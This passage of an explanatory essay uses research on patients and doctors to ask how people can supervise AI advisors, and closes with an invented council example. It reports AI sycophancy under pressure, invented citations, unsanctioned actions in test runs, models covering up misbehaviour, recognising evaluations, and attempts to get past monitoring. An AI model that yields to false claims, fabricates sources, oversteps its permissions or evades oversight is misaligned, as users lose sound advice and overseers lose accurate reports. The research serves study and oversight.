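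The models' written reasoning offers a possible explanation. Ping and colleagues examined 235,765 reasoning traces from two of the models, in trials where the model's instructions included the verified answer. When an invented source came after the first answer, the models spent 24% of their reasoning sentences on the user's claim and evidence, compared with 18% when it came in the original question. In one trace, the model noticed that the citation was implausible and kept its answer. In another, where the source had come with the question, the model invented an author and a study method to support the false claim.

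The models most often gave in when they wrote at length about their own previous answer instead of the medicine. After a challenge, they accepted the false claim in less than 2% of trials when such self-reflection was rare, but in about 77% when it took up more than 40% of the reasoning. Self-reflection may not have caused the mistake, because a model already likely to agree may write more about where it supposedly went wrong, and written reasoning does not always show what produced the answer.

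Repeated pressure produced much higher rates of unsafe answers in *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026), a benchmark of 600 five-turn conversations. Each simulated user held an unsafe belief, such as that it was fine to take two products containing the same painkiller. Joy and Farhan tested 20 models, mostly open-weight, and counted an answer as unsafe if it supported the belief in practice, even if it included warnings.

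| Turn | What the user did | Unsafe | Unclear or safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked the question | 5.9% | 94.1% |
| 2 | Cited personal experience | 58.5% | 41.5% |
| 3 | Cited friends and family | 39.0% | 61.0% |
| 4 | Cited articles or videos | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| 5 | Demanded agreement | 75.7% | 24.3% |

The fall at turn 3 is less reassuring than it looks, because 46.3% of the answers at that turn were ambiguous. The users always applied pressure in the same order, so we can't tell whether articles and videos are especially persuasive or whether the pressure from earlier turns had added up by turn 4. Accumulated pressure may also explain why cited material seems to sway the models here but not in the study by Ping and colleagues, whose users challenged the model only once.

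GPT-5.4 mini did best, giving unsafe answers on 21.9% of turns, but it gave at least one in half of its conversations. The models were most vulnerable when users resisted seeking care for worrying symptoms. The user was always wrong, as with the requests for opioids and scans, so these tests measure the harm pressure does but not how often it corrects a mistake.

### Models that recheck their work

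The best recent evidence that challenging an AI can improve its answer comes from arithmetic problems. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. Six of the models also answered problems that required tracking two numbers through many steps.

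When the user mildly disputed an answer to one of these problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 65 percentage points more likely to abandon the answer if it was wrong than if it was right. The objection gave the model a reason to redo the calculation, which is the kind of review a supervisor hopes to prompt. Only 15% of its replies showed numerical work when the user did not object, but 70% to 91% did under four of the six civil objections, and most of those replies ended with the right answer.

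Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points, when the user stated the opposite answer with fair confidence. It switched in 98% of the replies where it showed no work. A user who saw only that both models changed many answers would miss this difference, but could look for it by checking whether the new answer comes with a new calculation.

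Medical questions rarely allow such a clean recalculation. But the arithmetic results and the medical reasoning traces both fit the idea that models do better when they return to the problem than when they focus on having been challenged. Huang and Zhang ran most of their models without extended reasoning, so the versions people use for hard questions may recheck their work more often.

Huang and Zhang also asked moral questions, without marking the answers as right or wrong, and found that resistance to one kind of objection did not predict resistance to another. When a user stated an opinion, GPT-5 mini moved towards it 38 percentage points more often than it changed its answer without any objection. A mild dispute that named no alternative moved it by only 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to the mild dispute. Claude Opus 5 did not measurably yield to either kind of objection,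 however uncertain it was. A company that tests its chatbot only with users who suggest an alternative could therefore miss how it responds to "Are you sure?"

A change of answer can still be a sign of uncertainty, because objections had much larger effects on questions where a model's answers had varied when the researchers asked it repeatedly. But in the most easily moved models, about half of the total effect came from questions they had answered the same way all 21 times. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven leading models also differed widely in how often they abandoned right answers when given counterarguments, and their accuracy did not predict these differences.

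### Models that defend a wrong answer

A model that never changes its answer when challenged will also keep its mistakes, and it may defend them persuasively. Manoranjan and colleagues recount the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia whose AI system convinced him in 2025 that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. The AI cited a study in support but misrepresented it. Riley's son asked two doctors who had written the study for their opinions, and they contradicted the AI. Riley still refused treatment until it was too late, and died of the cancer. The AI's sycophancy and its persuasive defence of an error were parts of the same failure, because it agreed with its user against the experts.

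Huang and Zhang tested whether written reasoning can protect an error from correction. They replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers with step-by-step calculations, some of which contained a planted mistake. When the user disputed a wrong answer, the objection had 29 to 41 percentage points less effect if the answer came with a faulty calculation than if it had no calculation. The model still corrected faulty calculations far more often (57% and 38% under two objections) than it abandoned sound ones (6% and 4%). The experiment used only 21 sets of problems, and the protection for sound calculations was uncertain when the researchers tried new ones.

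Models also tend to stick with an answer once they have given it. When Huang and Zhang asked for an answer again without objecting to the first, the models repeated their first answer more often than we would expect if they had started afresh. A second doctor should form an opinion before seeing the first doctor's, and for the same reason, a user who wants a more independent second answer may do better to ask in a new conversation, although both answers may contain the same mistake.

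Agreement among several models can also mislead another model. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) tested models that saw other AI systems' answers before revising their own. Harmful changes increased much more when all the others were wrong than helpful changes did when all the others were right. Asking the model to reason step by step or to reflect before revising did not reliably solve the problem.

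### Training and instructions

Developers can reduce yielding fairly easily. Laban and colleagues trained one small model on invented "Are you sure?" conversations and cut the accuracy it lost when challenged by 60%. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models within the same family usually yielded less, as did models trained to reason. Medical training may also help. When challenged with a close alternative, MedGemma kept 60% of its correct diagnoses, while Gemma, the model it was built on, kept only 18%. Size doesn't reliably predict yielding across families, though. In the emergency simulations, GPT-4.1 nano gave in 9% of the time and GPT-5 mini 47%.

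Instructions are a weaker remedy. In the tests by Joy and Farhan, telling models not to be sycophantic reduced unsafe answers from 58% to 44%, but 78% of the conversations still contained at least one. Turning on extended reasoning delayed the first unsafe answer by an average of 1.8 turns in GPT-OSS-20B but brought it forward by 0.4 turns in a small Phi model. When Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the models' instructions, the models still accepted the false claim in 6.3% of challenges, compared with 7.8% without it.

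A model trained to resist pressure may also resist good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured responses to pressure and to evidence separately in four small open-weight models. The researchers objected to right answers without giving evidence, and gave the models a relevant reference note after wrong ones. A good advisor would keep its answer in the first case and correct it in the second.

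Training Llama-3.1-8B to withstand objections made it abandon 33 percentage points fewer of its right answers on a set of fact-checking questions. But it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when it received the evidence. On questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training improved both its ability to keep right answers and its ability to correct wrong ones, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Training on both goals together helped, but every model still had trouble with at least one of the four sets of questions. Many of the same internal components were involved in yielding to pressure and in responding to evidence, which may explain why it is hard to change one without the other.

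The models also gave evidence less weight when it came from the user. Before this training, Gemma-3-4B corrected 60% of its wrong answers after receiving a reference note, but only 45% when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. The other three models showed smaller drops. Some caution makes sense for general facts, because users can be wrong. The same caution would be a mistake with private information such as Tomás's heart failure, where the user is often the only source. Ma and colleagues did not test evidence of that kind.

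## What carries over from patients to people supervising AI

A finding about patients applies to AI only if its cause in the clinic is also present when the advisor is a machine. Families help hospitals because they know things the staff don't, and users can help a chatbot for the same reason. But licences, lawsuits and other doctors also protect patients, and someone supervising an AI system may have weaker protections or none.

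### Lessons that may carry over

The value of private information is the lesson most likely to carry over. Families' calls under Martha's Rule often changed the treatment of patients whose early warning scores were too low to trigger a review, and people in the British chatbot experiment left out symptoms that the models needed. A more capable system could ask better questions and read more records, so users will probably have fewer facts to add as AI improves, though they will still have to say what they want.

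The evidence only weakly supports stating values before hearing advice. Values exercises cut the share of choices that went against patients' values by only 4 percentage points, and in the German experiment a recommendation swayed patients more when it came after their first choice. Some AI models also shift towards any opinion the user states. A lay supervisor might therefore write down what matters, such as a maximum cost or an acceptable risk, but not mention a preferred answer until the model has replied.

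Questions seem to do less damage than demands. Actors who asked for Paxil by name appeared to lead doctors away from good decisions more often than those who asked whether some medicine might help, though the trial was small. But the question "Are you sure?" also made AI models less accurate on average. A model can respond to it by just apologising and changing its answer. It is harder to answer "What would have to be true for monitoring to be the better choice?" by simply agreeing. Tests of AI have mostly used doubts and assertions, so it is a guess that questions like this would work better.

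As the advisor improves, the case for letting laypeople trigger a review rather than override the advice gets stronger, because a layperson with the final say has fewer mistakes to fix and more good advice to wrongly reject. The review has to re-examine the advice, as when an objection led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo its calculations. Override still makes sense when a decision depends on values, since no reviewer can overrule Tomás about how much he dreads radiation.

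Martha's Rule also lets families reach clinicians who did not write the treatment plan. A button that sends a complaint about an AI to another copy of the same model would not provide this kind of outside review. The hospital figures have no comparison group, so the case for outside review rests more on common sense than on measured benefits.

### Protections that may be missing

A doctor who gives bad advice can lose a licence or a lawsuit, but an AI model can't, so legal pressure has to work through the company that makes it. Liability also works only if a court can tell whether a bad outcome was caused by bad advice or by chance, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubted that courts could do this in medicine.

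Doctors also usually give advice before anything happens to the patient, so Tomás can still refuse. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone checks them. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of being right, and mistakes are unrelated, the chance that every step is right is about 37%. Someone who sees only the finished work may not know which step to question, and some actions are hard to undo. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs.

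Another urologist can check the first one's work, but people will be able to check only some of the answers from an AI system that surpasses every expert. They can check some because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, engineers may be able to test a design that none of them could have produced. There is no such test for a forecast of how Tomás will feel in ten years, and the sandwiching experiments need experts who can grade the results.

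An AI advisor might also mislead people on purpose. Some doctors do this for money, but patients can know that surgeons earn more from surgery and discount their advice, as they do in Xiang's model. An AI system might have an aim that neither its user nor its developer knows about. It might also learn which checks people use and prepare answers that pass them. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, urged developers to treat the tools that record AI systems' actions as security-critical, because those systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Research on patients is of little help with this problem because few doctors try to defeat their patients' checks.

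### Second opinions that share mistakes

A user can paste a question into another company's chatbot in a few seconds. How much this helps depends on whether the two systems make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, which suggests models' mistakes could overlap more as models improve.

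Models' mistakes overlapped even more on a benchmark of legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote included weaker models, so shared mistakes may not be the only reason the majority did badly.

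*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Part of this correlation would appear even between unconnected forecasters, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome. Forecasters all tend to be too low on events that happen and too high on events that don't.

Shared training data, similar designs and similar training from human feedback are likely causes of the overlap. Some questions also have a tempting wrong answer that would fool even advisors with nothing in common. The Polish primary-care cases suggest that both the systems' similarities and the difficulty of the questions matter. If the five AI systems' mistakes had been unrelated, all five would have missed about one case in 1,000. All five missed eight of the 150 cases, but the physicians missed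 nearly all of those too, so difficult cases must explain part of the overlap.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a hard science question on which all four models chose the same answer, but a different one was marked correct. The models may share a misconception, or the question or its answer key may be faulty. The study found signs that models from different companies confidently make the same mistakes, but its comparison used only 46 questions, and some of the results could be due to chance.

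An invented example illustrates the problem with overlapping errors. Two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and when both are wrong they choose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both models get wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 99% | 94% |
| First model's mistakes that disagreement exposes | 91 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

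Even when two models' mistakes overlap, the second still catches nearly half of the first one's errors, which is well worth a few seconds' work. But when the models agree, their answer is wrong about five times as often as it would be if their mistakes were unrelated. Tomás would probably learn more from a person who had looked at his biopsy than from a third chatbot.

Shared mistakes also distort the judgement of an AI that supervises another AI. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrated less accurate models, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong. A weak AI judge would therefore underrate a superhuman advisor.

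### When approval trains the advisor

A patient who rewards agreeable advice influences one doctor slightly, but a user who does the same may influence how a model answers millions of other people, because developers use people's ratings in training. If a model drops a right answer after the user objects, and the user gives the new answer a thumbs-up, that rating rewards the model for giving in.

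Suppose a model knows the right answers to 1,000 questions, and most raters share a misconception about 200 of them. If training teaches the model to maximize approval, it will answer 800 questions correctly and give the popular wrong answer to the other 200. It will be 80% accurate, like its raters, however much it knows. One-off mistakes by individual raters matter less because they tend to cancel out over many ratings, but collecting more ratings won't remove a misconception that most raters share, and a more capable model will be better at predicting it.

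Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had limited sycophancy.

American hospitals face a milder version of this pressure, because Medicare has tied part of their payments to patient surveys since 2012. That year, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues published *The Cost of Satisfaction*, based on a survey of almost 52,000 American adults. The most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on healthcare than the least satisfied quarter and died at 1.26 times the rate (confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53). Doctors who agree to unnecessary tests and drugs may please their patients while harming them. But sicker people may also see their doctors more often and come to like them,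 and the researchers could adjust only for the illnesses they knew about.

Later research mostly suggests the opposite. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies and found that better patient experience generally went with safer and more effective care. In *Patient Satisfaction and Quality of Surgical Care in US Hospitals*, Tsai, Orav and Jha (2015) found that the death rate among surgical patients was 3.1% at the hospitals with the most satisfied patients and 3.6% at those with the least satisfied.

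These results don't necessarily conflict. A hospital's average score may reflect attentive nurses and clear explanations, while one patient's score may depend on whether the doctor agreed to a scan. The informed students in China were less satisfied although they received fewer unneeded antibiotics. Approval therefore partly reflects quality, but an advisor can also earn it without giving better advice, and training will favour whatever earns approval. Developers can reduce the problem by asking people to rate advice after the outcome is known, or by having experts rate it for as long as they are able to judge it.

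### Copies, repeats and tests

In some ways, AI systems are easier to supervise than doctors. A user can ask a model the same question again in a new chat, where their reaction to the first answer can't influence the second. A patient can't do this with a urologist, who will remember the first conversation.

A supervisor could give the same case to 100 fresh copies of the model, telling half that the patient hopes for radiation and half that he hopes to avoid it. If 80% of the first group recommend radiation and only 30% of the second do, the advice depends heavily on what the model is told the patient wants. Some influence is reasonable when the right choice depends on the patient's preferences, but the forecast of how the tumour will grow should be the same in both groups. Huang and Zhang used a similar method when they replayed conversations with and without the user's objection.

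Supervisors can also test a model on many cases with known answers. If it makes no mistakes on 60 cases, its true error rate on such cases could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 cases without a mistake, that upper limit falls to about 1%. Patients can rarely test a doctor this way, because few doctors would agree to work through 300 test cases before an appointment.

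These advantages address much of the worry about honest mistakes, but they help less with a mistake that every copy makes. Cases with known answers are ones that somebody could already settle, so success on them may not extend to harder questions. Testing on past events with known outcomes may not solve this, because the model may have read about the outcomes in training, as may have happened with some of the forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*.

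A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A clean test record is therefore stronger evidence that a model is competent than that it is not deceptive.

### Doctors as the check on medical AI

Few patients can check medical AI themselves, so regulators want a clinician to do it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who can't be relied on to catch the AI's errors.

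The article describes an endocrinologist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and thinks it is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the tool's assessment, the patient may have a needless biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to document the decision and reassure the patient, and may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. The doctor could easily agree to the biopsy without believing it is needed, much as patients go along with doctors they disagree with.

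In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to design the doctor's task more carefully. Their version of Google's AMIE system interviews the patient but may not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI agent checks every reply and removes anything that sounds like individual advice. The system then writes a case note and a draft message to the patient. A doctor sees these beside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

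The researchers tested this on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. For comparison, two groups conducted the interviews under the same restriction: early-career doctors, and a mix of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. More experienced doctors reviewed the work of the AI and both groups. The AI took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and the final decisions after review were better too. Reviewing took less time than full consultations had taken doctors in earlier work.

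The final decisions may have been better because the doctors started with better drafts, so they don't prove that the doctors caught the AI's mistakes. The human groups also worked in an unfamiliar way, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates them. The reviewing doctors read the AI's diagnosis before deciding on their own, which could make their agreement less independent. One of the AI's case notes didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care. A reviewer can easily miss that kind of error because nothing in the note is false.

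The design addresses one of Toro-Tobon's complaints by giving the doctor separate time and the evidence needed to review the case. But the doctor remains accountable, and the arrangement works only while doctors can recognise a bad plan.

### Outside review of an AI developer

When a company says its models are safe, the public, much like a patient, needs a second opinion from someone who has seen the records. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave one for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and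 were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, but it included examples missing from the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The specialists at Best Doctors also depended on records, but they had the patient's complete file, whereas Anthropic, the company under review, had chosen what the reviewers could see.

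That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It said evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

The first results came in November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The better access may have helped the reviewers reach this view, but they were examining a different part of the report. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic in May, when it had less access, for not adequately supporting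 an earlier report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

Reviewers with full access can still have trouble sharing their evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the November review. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers therefore have to trust the second opinion much as they would have trusted the first, though METR has less reason to play down the risk.

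Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. METR's November finding shows that it will contradict Anthropic in public, but being willing to disagree doesn't give it the power to stop anything. The NHS contract will require English hospitals to run Martha's Rule helplines whether or not their managers welcome the calls, whereas METR is closer to a consultant whom a hospital has invited in and can ask to leave.

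Outside reviewers can also test a company's safeguards directly, without depending on how well the company has described its own system. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

### A town council with an AI planner

Suppose a town council has to repair an old stone bridge for about £3 million or replace it for about £9 million. It subscribes to an AI planner, and none of its nine councillors is an engineer. They could proceed like this:

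1. Before anyone opens the planner, each councillor writes down what matters, such as how much the town can borrow and how long the road may stay closed. They leave out which option they prefer. The trials of values exercises offer modest support for this, but applying them to a council is an analogy.

2. The council asks residents what the planner's data might lack, then has the planner summarise the situation so that people can correct it. A farmer points out that harvest lorries use the bridge because they can't fit through the tunnel. This step has good evidence behind it, both from hospitals and from people who left out details when they consulted chatbots, though none of it concerns planning.

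3. Councillors ask for all the options, including waiting five years, with the likely costs and the chance of overspending. Only then do they ask for a recommendation, and the planner favours replacement. In the Sydney trial, doctors gave better information when actors asked questions like these. It is an analogy to expect the same from AI, and the trial did not test whether decisions improved.

4. One councillor thinks the traffic forecast is too high. The clerk opens several new sessions and asks the planner to recalculate it from the original counts, mentioning the councillor's doubt in only half of them. In both halves, the planner finds that it had counted the lorries twice. Experiments on AI arithmetic directly support this step, and comparing the two halves shows whether the doubt alone changed the answer.

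5. The council gives the surveys and traffic counts to another company's model, without the first recommendation, and asks it for the weaknesses of each option. There is direct evidence that a capable critic can help a weaker AI judge, but it comes from code and logic puzzles. The measurements of correlated errors are a reason not to be too reassured if the two models agree.

6. The clerk tests the planner on 30 bridges that other towns finished after its training ended. On average, replacements cost a fifth more than it predicted, so the council adds a fifth to the £9 million. This step rests on ordinary statistics and owes nothing to the research on patients. It would not reveal a planner that behaved well only when it recognised a test.

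7. Any two councillors, or the town's road inspector, can send the plan to a county engineer whom the planner's maker neither chose nor pays. Two of them do, and the engineer inspects the arches and finds them sounder than the old survey suggested. This is an analogy with Martha's Rule, and it would fail if the planner's reasoning were beyond any engineer.

8. The council votes to repair the bridge and records its reasons, but waits to rate the planner's advice. Two years later, it compares the actual cost and length of the closure with the forecast and sends those figures to the planner's maker. *Supervising unreliable experts* recommends this kind of retrospective because it also teaches supervisors enough about the subject to ask better questions next time. Delaying the rating is an inference from how approval trains models, without a trial behind it. It will also tell the maker nothing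 about the forecast for the new bridge, which the town never built.
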